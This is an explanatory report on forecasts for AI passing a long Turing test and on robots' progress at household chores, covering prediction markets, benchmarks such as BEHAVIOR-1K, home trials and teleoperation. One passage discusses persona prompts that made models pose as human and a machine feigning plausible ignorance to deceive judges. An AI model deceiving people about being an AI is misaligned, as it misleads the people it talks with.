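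Researchers tried to answer subcognitive questions with text statistics long before chatbots became capable. A program called PMI-IR estimated how closely two words were related by counting how often they appeared near each other on web pages. French and Labiouse's *Why co-occurrence information alone is not sufficient to answer subcognitive questions* compares how people and PMI-IR rated lawyers as various other things, such as slimeballs or telephones. People rated slimeballs and sharks among the highest, and kangaroos and telephones near the bottom. PMI-IR rated slimeballs near the bottom and telephones, computers and cats near the top, with children higher still.

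PMI-IR clearly failed, but this is poor evidence about language models, which learn much more from text than how often two words appear together. A current chatbot can easily explain why people call lawyers sharks, because people have written that comparison down many times. The hard version of French's test would use hundreds of ratings, many of them for words the judge made up just before the test.

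Even then, French's scoring rule might favour the machine. Suppose people's ratings of "Flugblogs" as a name for a cereal range from 0 to 8 and average 3. A machine that gives the average rating on every such question will score as more human than almost any person, because nearly everyone departs from the average on some questions. A model that learned from the writing of millions of people might well lean towards typical answers. The judge would then have to look for answers that are too typical, and the machine's makers could respond by adding some unusual ones. Priming is less useful in a chat window, because it changes response times by only a small fraction of a second and the machine can control when it sends its messages.

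French claimed that no computer could pass a rigorous test without having lived as humans do. That now looks too strong, because text carries many of the associations he had in mind. His method is still a good one for a judge who has two hours. The five-minute tests give little evidence about whether it would work, since most of the interrogators made small talk.

### What Metaculus and Manifold predict

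The Metaculus question about a long, informed, adversarial test has different rules from the bet.

| | Kurzweil-Kapor bet | Metaculus question |
|---|---|---|
| Judges | Three people of the committee's choice | Experts on current AI and how it fails |
| Human competitors | Three strangers to the judges | Experts on current AI who try to prove they are human |
| Medium | Text | Any, as long as it allows natural language |
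| Length | Two hours per interview | At least two hours |
| Pass mark | Fool two of three judges, and match or beat two of three foils in median rank | At least half the judges rate the machine more human than at least a fifth of the human competitors |
| What settles it | A test under the bet's rules by the end of 2029 | A credible published report of a pass |

The Metaculus pass mark is low. The machine competes with five humans and passes if half the judges pick one of the humans as most likely to be the machine. Random guessing would identify the machine one time in six, so it can pass even if the judges do three times better than chance. The test is still hard because everyone involved knows how AI systems fail and is trying to make this one lose.

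In October 2025 the forecasters gave a 25% chance of a pass by 9 November 2026 and a 75% chance by October 2033. In August 2025, when the Metaculus median was 10 March 2029, they gave a 1.3% chance to a date after 2100. This group therefore almost entirely rules out a wait of centuries for a machine that can pass as human in conversation, even through hours of expert questioning.

Forecasters were more confident about the bet. In late October 2025, 525 people gave Kurzweil's side an 85% chance in response to *Before 2030, will an AI complete the Turing Test* (Barnett, 2020). The question about expert judges sounds harder, and its forecasters gave a median date of May 2029 and a 75% chance of a pass by October 2033. That probably implies about a 55% chance by the end of 2029. The two forecasts are hard to reconcile if they depend only on what machines can do. Expert judges could explain some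 of the 30-point difference, but the bet's rules also provide for a final session in 2029, while nobody has promised to run the other test. The two groups of forecasters also differed, and only 175 people answered the question about expert judges.

Traders on Manifold, a site where people bet mostly play money on future events, gave Kurzweil lower odds. In July 2025, the market *Will Ray Kurzweil win his 2029 Turing Test bet with Mitchell Kapor?* implied a 60% chance. That November, two other markets on the bet, listed beside *Which AI model will first pass the Longbets version*, stood at 52% and 55%.

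Traders on Manifold's *AGI When?* market bet on the year in which a system capable of passing a high-quality test will first exist. In March 2026, the market showed an expected year of 2036, although a second reading from about the same time was 2038. The expected year is a mean, so it isn't directly comparable with the Metaculus median, which is at least seven years earlier. The mean also depends on how traders treat distant dates, since they use 2049 to cover every later year as well. If they gave a 65% chance to 2029 and a 35% chance to 2049, the mean would be 2036, even though they thought a capable machine more likely than not by the end of 2029. One trader noticed this effect when the headline year was 2031 and the probabilities for 2025 to 2029 added up to 62%.

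In May 2026, the market's mean forecast was 2046. Because dates after 2048 are counted as 2049, that mean implies at most a 15% chance of a capable machine by the end of 2029, which is hard to reconcile with the 52% to 60% that traders gave the bet in the second half of 2025. The 2046 figure could easily come from a display fault or a few odd trades, so it would be a mistake to conclude that the expected date has moved ten years later since March.

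When that market opened, Metaculus forecasters put the bet at about 88%, and their median date for the site's own hard test was July 2028. By October 2025 these figures were 85% and May 2029. The median date was now about ten months later, even though models had become better at conversation. Forecasters may have come to see the test as harder, or begun to doubt that anyone would run it soon.

### Why a capable machine might still fail

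A reader of the blog Astral Codex Ten points out that a machine with general intelligence would fail at once if it honestly admitted that it was a computer. Companies generally want their assistants to say that they are AI. One trader on Manifold sold their holdings because they expected leading models to be heavily constrained against appearing human, which would delay any pass by years while someone built a less constrained alternative.

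This worry seems overdone for the bet. A persona prompt was enough to make GPT-4.5, GPT-5 and LLaMA pose as people. LLaMA's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) are available to download, so anyone with enough computing power can train it further. Kurzweil chooses the computer for any session he calls, so he could commission a version built to deceive, whereas nobody has that role in the Metaculus question.

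A machine can also reveal itself by answering too well. In UC San Diego's article on the five-minute tests, Bergen says that AI can already answer many questions faster and more accurately than people, so the test increasingly measures humanlikeness. Suppose a machine claims to be a 34-year-old plumber from Leeds. Over two hours, a judge can ask about tax law, Portuguese verbs, organic chemistry and the 1974 World Cup. A single perfect paragraph on Portuguese verbs could expose the machine, so it has to estimate how much such a plumber would know, make believable mistakes about the rest, and remember an hour later what it pretended not to know.

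This kind of acting is a separate skill, and most paying customers have no use for it. A reader commenting on *Update to Samotsvety AGI timelines*, a forecast by a group of well-regarded forecasters, notes that people might be able to tell an AI from a human long after AI has transformed the economy. The reader adds that a machine could pass and still have little economic effect, for example if it cost too much to run. A late date for this test therefore does not imply a late date for capable AI, or vice versa.

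Finally, somebody has to run the test. *On the Loebner Silver Prize (a Turing test)* reports that the Loebner Prize, an annual Turing-test contest, no longer exists. Most researchers gave up the Turing test as a formal benchmark years ago, according to *Beyond the Turing Test* (2026) from CHIA, an AI centre at the University of Cambridge. In *AI has (sort of) passed the Turing Test*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus writes that few people in AI take the test seriously and that few should. An AI company gains little from running 72 hours of interviews to prove that its product can deceive people into thinking it is human.

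Kurzweil's rules only partly solve this problem. Either man, or the third committee member, can call a session before 2029 if they raise the money, but the Long Now Foundation doesn't have to hold more than two of these early sessions. A session in 2029 should then decide the matter. A commenter on Manifold suggests that one of the men might concede without a test. For example, Kapor might decide that machines were clearly good enough, even if their makers had trained them to be honest.

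"Could pass" and "has passed" are therefore different events, possibly years apart, and the forecasts don't all cover the same one. The *AGI When?* market is about when a capable system exists. The Metaculus question resolves when a report is published, and the Manifold market on Kurzweil winning resolves when the Long Now Foundation announces it. This difference alone can produce a large gap between forecasts. Suppose two forecasters both think there is a 90% chance that a machine will be good enough by the end of 2029, but one thinks it 95% likely that a suitably trained machine will then face a valid test, and the other thinks it 60% likely. Their forecasts for the bet are about 86% and 54%, close to the Metaculus and Manifold figures, although they agree about the technology.

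People may still dispute the result after a test is completed. Rapaport (2026) notes in *Has AI Succeeded?* that people disagree about whether language models have already passed the Turing test. A two-hour test with rules fixed in advance should leave less room for disagreement, provided the committee decides what counts as passing before it sees the votes.

### Voice and video

A machine could win the bet without a voice or a face, which the Metaculus question allows but does not require. A broader Metaculus question, about general AI, includes a two-hour adversarial test in which people can exchange images and audio files as well as text, according to Longterm Wiki. This test is still easier than a phone call, because a machine can take half a minute to prepare an audio file. On a call, a pause of two or three seconds before each reply would soon seem strange.

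Judges in *Human or Machine?* took machines for people only 16% of the time in spoken dialogues. If each of the bet's three judges independently had the same chance of being fooled, a machine would fool at least two of them, as the first voting condition requires, about 7% of the time. A real person whom each judge had a 70% chance of believing would convince at least two about 78% of the time. The comparison is rough, since the judges in the experiment were classifying dialogues and the bet's judges would spend two hours asking their own questions. But it suggests that machines' success in text chats doesn't automatically carry over to calls.

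A synthetic voice can also sound real without any machine holding a conversation. Listeners who mistake a cloned voice for a real person may be hearing words that a person wrote. Similarly, when someone wears a synthetic face on a video call, a human is still listening and answering. To pass by video, a machine has to hold the conversation live while producing a realistic voice and face, with expressions and lip movements that match what it is saying.

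On video, the judge can also set physical tests, such as asking the other participant to pass a hand slowly in front of their face, pour water into a glass, or read the label on something the judge holds up to the camera. A machine without hands could pass by generating convincing video of them, but it would have to get the physics of the scene right at the speed of conversation while also doing everything a text test demands. A machine that could withstand two hours of this could almost certainly withstand two hours of typed questions, so a forecaster who accepts May 2029 for the Metaculus test should expect a pass by live video no earlier than that, and probably later.

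## How well do robots now perform everyday physical tasks?

Robots are much further from doing housework in unfamiliar homes than language models are from passing as human in conversation. In warehouses, robots pick up and move varied goods with success rates above 99%. The maker of one humanoid robot reports that the robot completed 56% of its attempts at three chores in 30 unfamiliar homes. The widely quoted statistic that robots fail 88% of household tasks comes from a simulation, where the best scores have since more than tripled.

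### Which jobs robots can do alone

*Where Autonomy Works* (Rivière and Denain, 2026), written for the research organisation Epoch AI, rates 14 tasks by how close robots are to doing them without human control. Each rating is based on the robot that did the task best, humanoid or not. The ratings exclude robots that follow a fixed script or that a person steers, and therefore most of the industrial robots now at work.

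| Task | Stage | Success | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picking varied items in a warehouse | Production | Over 99% | Close to human, sometimes faster |
| Inspecting things underwater | Production | Probably well above 99% | No comparison |
| Delivering food | Pilot | High, according to operators | About 7 km/h on wheels |
| Taking a person through a large building | Pilot | Not measured directly | Slow, especially with lifts |
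| Sorting parcels on a conveyor belt | Works in the lab | About 95% over an hour | 4 times slower than a person |
| Folding basic laundry | Works in the lab | 95% for T-shirts, 75% for jeans | 5 times slower for towels, at least 10 for jeans |
| Tidying a bedroom | Works in the lab | Often fails at the first try | Slow |
| Cleaning a kitchen | Major limits | Parts of the job only | From 40% slower to over 4 times slower |
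| Taking out the rubbish | Major limits | Parts of the job only | About 10 times slower |
| Watering plants | Major limits | Spills, and wets the leaves | Within 2 times human |
| Inserting keys and other small objects | Major limits | About 52% across one company's set of hard tasks | 3 to 5 times slower |
| Connecting cables inside a PC | Major limits | Nobody has tried the whole job | 27 seconds per plug in an easier setting |
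| Cooking simple meals | Early research | Fragments only | 2.5 times slower for a sandwich |
| Assembling IKEA furniture | Early research | Fragments only | No comparison |

Only four of the 14 tasks have reached the pilot or production stage, and none of those four is housework. Three consist mostly of moving around, which requires less precision than handling objects. A robot can be ten centimetres off course when crossing a room but not when reaching for a glass. The fourth is warehouse picking, where the owner can arrange the building around the robot. Amazon's Vulcan arm works in an area without people and calls for human help with the rare item it can't manage.

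Some of the ratings are low because people still do much of the job. In the closest attempt at furniture assembly, a robot at Berkeley positioned one type of plank while a person put in all the screws. In the most advanced cooking demonstrations, people had already peeled and cut the ingredients.

Rivière and Denain say robots are typically 3 to 10 times slower than people. They do not think speed is the main obstacle, because a robot can work 20 hours a day, but that argument holds only at the fast end of their range. In 20 hours, a robot working at a third of human speed does almost seven hours of human work, which is close to a full shift, while one working at a tenth of human speed does only two. Slowness matters less in a home, since nobody minds much if the laundry takes all afternoon while they are out.

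How well robots fold laundry depends heavily on the item. A DYNA Robotics robot folded more than 850 napkins in 24 hours with 99.4% success and no human help, at about 60% of human speed. The company's robots also folded over 200,000 towels for commercial clients in three months, and 99% were good enough. Towels and napkins are flat and nearly identical. A robot from another company, Physical Intelligence, takes about twenty times as long as a person to fold an inside-out T-shirt.

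Most of the demonstrations took place where the robot had trained, or with the objects it had trained on, so they give no evidence that its skills transfer. Rivière and Denain found good evidence of transfer to unseen homes for only two of the six household tasks, laundry and tidying. Physical Intelligence trained its tidying robot in about 104 homes, then tried it in new ones. Even there, nobody had tested harder changes, such as a dishwasher that is nearly full instead of nearly empty, or food that has dried onto the plate. Strangers' kitchens differ in these ways, so the coffee test would include such changes.

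### How a model turns camera images into movements

Most of the object-handling robots in the Epoch review run on a robot foundation model, a large model that learns from broad data before its makers adapt it to particular tasks. Older robots use separate programs for seeing, planning and moving. A vision-language-action model combines the three in one network, as the *AI Index Report 2026* from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI) explains.

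Larchenko, Zarin and colleagues (2026), in *One Policy for 100 Household Tasks*, describe such a model in detail. They adapted π0.5, which Physical Intelligence developed, to control a simulated robot with a wheeled base, a bending torso and two arms. It works in a loop:

1. Three cameras, one on the head and one on each wrist, take a picture. The model divides each picture into 256 patches and turns each patch into a list of numbers.
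2. The model adds 21 numbers that describe the current state of the robot's base, torso, arms and grippers.
3. It adds the task. π0.5 normally reads an instruction in words, but Larchenko and colleagues gave each of their 100 chores a learned code instead. Their version therefore can't follow an instruction for a new chore.
4. A vision-language model, which has already learned from images and text how words relate to what a camera sees, processes all of this together.
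5. A smaller network, the "action expert", produces the next 30 movements, about one second's worth. Each movement is again 21 numbers, which set how the base rolls, how the torso bends, where each arm joint goes and how far the grippers open.
6. The robot moves, the cameras take new pictures, and the loop starts again.

The action expert produces movements by gradually removing random noise. In training, the network gets a set of movements a from a human demonstration, mixed with random noise ε to give x = tε + (1 − t)a, where t is between 0 and 1. It learns to predict ε − a, the direction from the real movements to the noise. When the robot is working, the network starts from pure noise at t = 1 and takes small steps in the opposite direction until t = 0, which leaves a set of movements that suits the scene. This method copes well with tasks that can be done in more than one way. If a person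 might grasp a cup from the left or the right, it can produce either grasp, whereas a network that averaged the demonstrations could send the hand into the middle of the cup.

One picture often doesn't show how far the robot has got with a chore. A closed fridge looks the same before and after the robot has put the food away. Larchenko and colleagues therefore divided each chore into two to nine stages, and the model estimates which stage the robot has reached.

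A newer type, the world action model, predicts both how the robot should move and how the scene will look next. He, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *WAM is capable in BEHAVIOR-1K*, built one on Nvidia's Cosmos 3, a model that can also generate video. They give their model pictures from the previous two seconds so it has some memory of what it has just done.

A humanoid on legs also has to stay upright while its arms work. Helix 02, a system from the California company Figure, uses three layers for this, according to The Decoder's *Figure AI shows robot that really puts its hip into dishwasher duty*. The top layer interprets language and plans the task. The middle layer turns readings from all the sensors into joint movements 200 times a second. The bottom layer corrects the robot's balance 1,000 times a second, using a small network trained on over 1,000 hours of human movement.

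Broad training seems to help. Rivière and Denain cite a Toyota Research Institute comparison in which a pretrained model matched or beat single-task models on nearly every task, across 1,800 real attempts and 47,000 simulated ones.

### Where the 88% figure comes from

In April 2026, Ticong reported in *Humanoid Robot Hype Meets an 88% Household Task Fail Rate* that robots fail roughly 88% of household tasks. This figure is the reverse of one in the AI Index, where Stanford HAI wrote in the highlights of the technical chapter that robots succeed in only 12% of "real household tasks". Stanford HAI's *Inside the AI Index* gives folding clothing and washing dishes as examples.

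The score comes from BEHAVIOR-1K, a set of 1,000 activities in simulated homes, so no real robot attempted any of these tasks. Researchers at Stanford based the activities on surveys of what people want robots to do. The body of the AI Index chapter correctly describes the benchmark as a simulation. The chapter's highlights also make a misleading contrast between the 12% and an 89.4% score on another benchmark, RLBench. RLBench is a simulation too, so the comparison is between short and long simulated tasks and can't measure the gap between a laboratory and a real house.

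The 12% is the winning team's result in the 2025 BEHAVIOR Challenge, a contest on 50 of the activities. The team, Robot Learning Collective, fully completed 62 of its 500 attempts (12.4%) on a hidden test set. The lowest-placed of the five teams that the AI Index lists completed 5.2%. The contest's main measure, the Q-score, gives partial credit for the share of a task's goals that a robot achieves, and the winning score was 26%.

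The conditions favoured the robot in some ways. It had 200 demonstrations of each task, recorded by people steering the simulated robot, and the contest used only three houses. It also had twice the average time those people had needed. Nothing in a simulation wears out, and a dropped glass doesn't have to be replaced. A robot that did no better in a real, unfamiliar house would be close to useless.

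But the winning system was also far from the best the method could do. In *Task adaptation of Vision-Language-Action model*, Larchenko, Zarin and Karnatak (2025) describe themselves as independent researchers. In their later paper, Larchenko and colleagues write that the 2025 model was clearly undertrained and still improving at the deadline. The 88% therefore measured how far three people had got by late 2025, and it was always likely to fall quickly.

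### What robots have scored since

It was surpassed within a year. The 2026 contest had 100 tasks in seven simulated houses and allowed only one and a half times the operators' average time. He and his colleagues came second. They fully completed 41.2% of their attempts on the hidden test set, and their Q-score was 61.5%.

Part of this increase could reflect easier tasks. The average human demonstration lasted 397 seconds in 2025 and 352 seconds in 2026, and because the old 50 tasks are still in the set, the new 50 must average about 306 seconds. *Toward the Era of Agentic Embodied Intelligence* (2026) allows a fairer comparison because it reports a success rate for the old tasks alone. That rate is 41.4% over 500 attempts, though it is self-reported and comes from the public test set rather than the hidden one. The failure rate on the tasks behind the headline is now nearer 59% than 88%.

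The average covers a wide range of results. In the same paper, the robot cooked a brisket in seven attempts out of ten but never managed to clean a patio. It earned 70% partial credit for tidying a bathroom but finished the job in only two attempts out of ten.

Larchenko and colleagues entered again with an improved version of their 2025 model, and its Q-score on the old tasks rose from 26% to 37%. They credit longer training, demonstrations of the 50 extra tasks, changes to the model and bug fixes, but can't say how much each contributed.

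On 14 tasks, the team also let a general-purpose language model, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, control the robot by writing short programs that tell it where to put its hands and base. Before the test, Astra practised each task in the simulator, studied the human demonstrations and wrote notes for later use. Its average Q-score on the 14 tasks was 64%, compared with 11% for the team's own model.

That contrast exaggerates Astra's advantage, because the team chose tasks where its own model was weak and, in many cases, where Astra had already done better in trials. But a broader result points the same way. According to He and colleagues, a separate group used Astra on all 100 tasks, with one attempt at each, and completed 37%. That was within a few points of the specialised runner-up, although OpenAI did not build Astra as a robot controller.

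These systems can be far too slow for a real kitchen. The simulation pauses while Astra computes its next action, which a real kitchen would not do, and Astra's attempts took about 17 times longer than the simulated events. The BEHAVIOR Challenge (2026) rules permit even more delay. They allow one second of computing for each step, and the simulation runs at 30 steps per second, so an entry could run 30 times slower than real time. The longest task, which must end after about 22 simulated minutes, could therefore take almost 11 hours. The smaller model that Larchenko and colleagues trained is much faster, taking about a tenth of a second to produce its next second of movement.

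One of the simulated tasks, setting up a coffee station in a kitchen, loosely resembles the coffee test. In a side experiment, Larchenko and colleagues trained two versions of their model on it, one of them with recordings of people correcting the robot's failures. The version trained with corrections scored 37% and the other 27%, a difference that could easily be chance. These were early models in a simulated house, so the scores don't predict how a robot would do on the real test. Even these scores include partial credit, and the task doesn't require getting into a stranger's home.

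### Trials in real homes and factories

The best evidence about unfamiliar homes comes from Figure, which published results for a newer system, Helix 2.5, on 17 September 2026. Its humanoid worked in 30 San Francisco Bay Area homes not used in its training, where it tidied living rooms, folded and put away towels, and made beds. According to Gulf News' *Robot walks into 30 stranger homes*, nobody intervened directly, and the robot could recover from some of its mistakes.

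The robot completed 56% of these attempts. An attempt counted only if the robot finished the whole chore, according to Market Business News' *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials*. A version with the same training on the three chores, but without broad pretraining on human behaviour, completed 9%. The 56% result is a big change since February, when the Epoch review found no evidence that Figure's robots could transfer their skills to new homes. However, the company reported these numbers itself, without peer review, and the robot had practised the three chores elsewhere. If the success rate is 56% for each chore and failures are independent, the robot would complete all three in the same home about 18% of the time.

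Figure's earlier dishwasher video, from January 2026, shows why a single success is weak evidence of reliability. The robot unloaded and reloaded a dishwasher in 61 consecutive actions over four minutes, apparently without anyone steering. It closed a drawer with its hip and lifted the dishwasher door with its foot. But the dishes were plastic, and The Decoder points out that Figure did not say how many attempts it needed. If each action succeeded 99% of the time, independently of the others, the robot would complete all 61 in about 54% of attempts. To complete them in 90% of attempts, it would need a success rate of about 99.8% on each action. A company could therefore produce the same video with an unreliable robot by recording several attempts and publishing the best.

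Other home robots come with less evidence, or with more human help:

- 1X sells its NEO robot for $20,000, with delivery in the United States due to start in 2026. According to Market Business News, it will arrive with basic autonomy, and owners can book a remote expert to supervise unfamiliar or more complicated jobs.
- UniX AI announced in April 2026 that its Panther robot had made beds and prepared breakfast in unmodified homes. R&D World's *UniX AI’s new robot can tackle your household chores* relays the company's claims, which include no success rate.
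- A SeeLight S1 robot in Wuhan fetched bread, heated fried chicken in a microwave and served breakfast in under eight minutes, as Shen and Du (2026), in *China’s first general-purpose humanoid robot undergoes real-home trials*, reported. That took place in a model apartment, though the first 100 robots have also gone out for household testing.

According to *Can a humanoid robot clean your house?* (Frandino, 2026), a San Francisco company was offering humanoids as a home cleaning service by October 2026. This shows that the service is for sale, but not how often the robot finishes the job.

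Factories are still easier for robots to work in than homes. At BMW's plant in South Carolina, Figure's older robot placed more than 90,000 metal parts for welding over about 1,250 hours, or about one part every 50 seconds. BMW added barriers and partitions for safety and improved the plant's 5G coverage. Because the robot did the same job throughout, the pilot is good evidence of its endurance but very weak evidence that it could do other jobs.

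Sport is even weaker evidence. In April 2026, Ticong reported that Beijing was about to hold a half-marathon with more than 100 humanoid robots running alongside people. A race tests balance, joints and batteries, but not the ability to handle objects. Figure says that most displays of jumping and dancing follow movements that engineers planned in advance, and that they fail if an object shifts. Doing the laundry, which Robohub's *Humanoid robots can sprint and box* (2026) mentions in its full headline, is a more useful test.

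### Could anyone mistake a robot for a person?

All of these results measure how well robots perform tasks. None of the trials tested whether a person would mistake the robot for a human, and a score on household tasks can't show that. People would immediately recognize some of the more capable machines as robots. The SeeLight S1 rolls across the floor, Panther has four wheels, and some of the best laundry robots are little more than a pair of arms.

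Makers can improve a robot's appearance without improving its ability to do physical tasks such as folding a sheet. Stanford HAI lists Ameca, a robot from the British company Engineered Arts, whose lifelike facial expressions are meant to engage customers. The listing describes a product feature and does not report a test with judges.

Even in Harnad's total Turing test, which ignores appearance, speed alone would expose most of today's robots. If a person folds a towel in ten seconds and a robot needs fifty, an observer can tell which is the robot without seeing its face. Work on other problems may also make robots move more naturally, since Figure already trains its balance network on recordings of people. The movement may still not look human to an observer, and Figure has little reason to care as long as the robot stays on its feet.

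*AI or Human?* suggests a comparison in which a person and a program control the same robot. This would make it easier for the program to pass as human, because people are also slow when they work through a robot's arms. In the 2026 BEHAVIOR contest, a successful attempt could take at most 50% longer in simulated time than the average human operator took, so a judge could not rely on a fivefold difference in speed to identify the program.

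A judge trying to tell whether a person or a model is controlling a robot would do well to watch what happens after a mistake. Larchenko and colleagues found that their model sometimes failed the same grasp repeatedly because its training data contained almost no recoveries. A person at the controls would usually try another angle after the second miss.

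## Is the robot's body or its control the main obstacle?

Control is the main obstacle in most chores that robots now attempt, because a person steering a similar robot can often finish the chore, if slowly. The body is the bigger problem for work that depends on touch or strong fingers, and for jobs where a falling robot could hurt someone. The two are hard to separate completely, since good control can make up for a clumsy hand and a better hand makes control easier.

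### If a person can do it through the robot

If a person can do a task by steering the robot remotely (teleoperation), the robot's arms, hands and motors are good enough for that task, and the obstacle is its control.

In *TeleDex*, Rayyan, Gilles and Cui (2026) tested teleoperation with seven people who had never used their system. Each wore a phone that tracked one hand and sent the hand's movements to a robot arm with a multi-fingered hand. After two minutes of practice, all seven managed all three tasks.

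| Task | Through the robot | With a person's own hands | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moving three objects across a surface and back | 74 seconds | 23 seconds | 3.2 |
| Pressing marked piano keys in order | 76 seconds | 21 seconds | 3.6 |
| Opening an egg carton and taking out what is inside | 19 seconds | 7 seconds | 2.7 |

The robot times average only the successful attempts. The person using their own hands moved at a pace suited to demonstrating the task, so the gap would be wider for someone in a hurry.

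1X's home robot NEO did less well in a Wall Street Journal test in October 2025. An operator in a virtual-reality headset controlled it, and it did none of the tasks on its own, according to Fortune (2025). It took two minutes to fold a shirt and nearly toppled over while closing the dishwasher, according to the passage quoted in Daring Fireball's *Joanna Stern on the 1X Neo, a Humanoid 'Robot' Housekeeper* (2025). DroneXL (2025) reports that loading a few glasses and dishes took five minutes. Fetching a bottle of water took 67 seconds, and Notebookcheck says the refrigerator door was the main difficulty. NEO's body can do these chores, but so slowly that owners might be disappointed even if its software matched the operator's skill.

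Operators do worse when a task depends on fine contact. In *Design, Control, and Teleoperation of a Dexterous Robotic Hand* (2026), an operator who could only see the hand succeeded at least 80% of the time with each of ten grasps. A grasp succeeded if the object stayed in place when the hand turned 90 degrees. Novices in *DexTeleop-0* (2026) picked up a peg every time but got it into the hole in only 52% of 25 attempts.

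A $10 million contest, the ANA Avatar XPRIZE, showed a similar pattern. Seventeen teams brought robots to its final in November 2022 (Behnke, Adams and Locke, *The $10 Million ANA Avatar XPRIZE Competition Advanced Immersive Telepresence Systems*, 2023). Judges steered the robots after less than an hour of training (Hauser, Watson and colleagues, *Analysis and Perspectives on the ANA Avatar XPRIZE Competition*, 2024). They had 25 minutes to complete ten tasks in a fixed order. *Team Northeastern's Approach to ANA XPRIZE Avatar Final Testing* (2023) reports that moving around and dealing with people were the easiest parts. Only four teams completed the last two tasks, unscrewing a bolt with a drill and finding the rougher of two rocks by touch alone. That count exaggerates the difficulty of those two tasks, because teams that got stuck earlier never reached them.

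*ViHaTeleop* (Zhu, Lai and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct comparison of human operators and software. Nine people steered a simulated arm and hand. The researchers then used about 50 recorded demonstrations to train policies for the same simulated body. Policies are programs that turn sensor readings into movements. The operators wore rings that vibrated when the robot's fingertips pressed on something, and some policies received touch data as well as images.

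| Simulated task | Operator, no touch feedback | Operator, vibrating rings | Policy, vision only | Policy, vision and touch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Putting a peg in a hole | 42% | 51% | 10% | 27% |
| Placing two fruits in a basket | 47% | 58% | 11% | 9% |
| Stacking three cubes | 24% | 29% | 27% | 36% |

With the fruit, control is clearly the problem, because operators succeeded about five times as often as the policies using the same hand. With the cubes, the policies did at least as well as the operators, but both failed most of the time, so the fault could lie with the hand, the control or both. Six of the nine operators had never used teleoperation before, and 50 demonstrations is very little training for the policies, so neither set of scores shows the best the hand can do.

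### What the test can't show

Remote control is itself a handicap, so a remotely controlled robot's failure at a task doesn't prove that its body is at fault. *DEX-Mouse* (2026) found that operators succeeded more often overall and finished sooner when they wore a robot hand on their own arm than when they steered it remotely. Remote operators had to translate between their own movements and the robot's point of view, which probably made it harder for them to put a peg in a hole.

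Delay also causes trouble. In *Glovity* (2025), operators used several systems to pick up an envelope. A camera-based system succeeded most often but took about four seconds longer than the competing glove. The camera system lagged, sometimes missed that the operator's thumb and finger had closed, and gave no sense of touch, so operators had to keep pinching until the grasp worked.

Zhu and colleagues' test of vibrating rings suggests how much the lack of touch matters. Operators used a real robot for six tasks. In one, they moved an egg into a bowl in 30 of 45 attempts without vibration and 36 of 45 with it. The difference on any single task could easily be chance, but success rose with vibration on all six. If vibration made no difference and the tasks were independent, that would happen one time in 64.

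Some of NEO's slowness may also come from remote control. According to Rivière and Denain, a robot from DYNA Robotics folds about 40 shirts an hour on its own, or one every 90 seconds. That is faster than NEO's operator managed, though the robots and shirts were different.

A successful attempt can mislead in the other direction, by hiding the limits of the robot's hand. Operators have used their own hands all their lives, so they notice when an object starts to slip and can turn it against the edge of a table if the robot's fingers can't. Their success shows that the body is good enough for a controller as resourceful as a person, but a less capable controller might need a better hand for the same job.

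Engineers can make up for a poorly suited body with better control, or make control easier by improving the body. In Physical Intelligence's *Moravec's Paradox and the Robot Olympics* (2025), a robot turned a sock inside out although its gripper was a poor shape for the job. Its model needed about eight hours of training data for this chore, and might have needed less with a slimmer gripper.

Most of these trials also last only minutes. They don't test whether the robot's fingers would survive a year of housework, or whether anyone could safely stand nearby.

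### Hands, batteries and wear

The simplest mechanical failures occur when a gripper is the wrong shape for the task. Physical Intelligence believes its robot can't turn an inside-out dress shirt the right way because the gripper is too wide to fit inside the sleeve. The robot also couldn't peel an orange without a metal tool. No software could solve these problems for that gripper, but the company expects its next hardware revision to fit the sleeve.

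The roboticist Rodney Brooks makes a broader case in *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity* (2025). His companies have built the Roomba vacuum cleaner and several industrial robots. He now sells wheeled warehouse robots, so he has a commercial interest in doubting humanoids, as their makers do in promoting them.

Brooks points out that the standard robot hand is still a pair of parallel fingers that open and close, a design from the mid-1960s. Laboratories have built many hands with jointed fingers, but in his view none is strong, robust and long-lasting enough for industry. The hand in *Design, Control, and Teleoperation of a Dexterous Robotic Hand* made 200 test grasps, whereas a household robot that grasped something once a minute for eight hours a day would make about 175,000 a year.

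Batteries are a smaller problem at home, where a robot can recharge between chores. Fortune reports that NEO runs for four hours on a charge. Rivière and Denain put the battery life of the best four-legged robots at two hours and that of wheeled ones at 10 to 20. A robot that needs to work 20 hours a day to make up for being slow would therefore do better on wheels.

Brooks also doubts that robots will become cheaper as quickly as computers did. Wladawsky-Berger (2025) quotes him as saying that today's machines may be about four times as large as they need to be for human-sized loads, so their price might eventually fall to a quarter of what it is now, for example from $20,000 to $5,000. This estimate covers only the savings from making robots smaller, and making more of them could lower the price further.

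### Why Brooks doubts that video can teach dexterity

Brooks's main argument is about the data that robots learn from, so it concerns both the body and control:

1. Makers promise that humanoids will take over manual work as people do it now. They therefore need hands about as capable as human hands.
2. Machine learning has succeeded with speech, images and language, but engineers first put the raw data into a suitable form. Speech software cuts sound into frames of about 25 milliseconds and splits them into frequency bands. Image networks keep neighbouring pixels together and look for the same pattern everywhere in a picture. Language models break text into words and parts of words, then turn each into a list of numbers that reflects how people use it.
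3. Engineers could do this because people had long recorded and transmitted sound, pictures and writing for other people. Nobody has a comparable way to record touch, store it and play it back.
4. Human dexterity depends on touch. A hand has about 17,000 touch receptors in its hairless skin, roughly 1,000 of them at each fingertip. In a pair of videos from Roland Johansson's laboratory in Sweden, a woman takes a match from a box and lights it in seven seconds. After an anaesthetic has numbed her fingertips, she fumbles repeatedly and takes four times as long.
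5. Figure and Tesla plan to teach their robots from video of people at work. Tesla's workers wear helmets and backpacks with five cameras.
6. Such video omits information that dexterity depends on, so collecting more of it will not be enough.

For example, video of a hand holding an egg shows where the fingers are, but a safe grip and one about to crack the shell can look almost identical. Training a network only to reproduce the visible movement therefore doesn't teach it to use the safe grip.

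Brooks also thinks most projects are teaching robots the wrong thing. A typical control policy maps current sensor readings directly to the next movement. He suspects that people follow a plan and use touch to adjust it, so a robot would have to learn to do both. He thinks the first profitable use of humanoids with even minimal dexterity is more than ten years away.

The match videos are weaker evidence than they seem, because the woman had learned to use her hands with touch and then suddenly lost it, whereas a robot could learn without touch from the start. One reader of Brooks's essay mentions a woman who was born without a sense of touch, lives independently and has a job. Brooks replies that her dexterity is very different from other people's, and that nobody without touch could reach into a bag, recognise an object they can't see and pull it out. He is surely right about the bag, but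 in many household chores the objects are visible.

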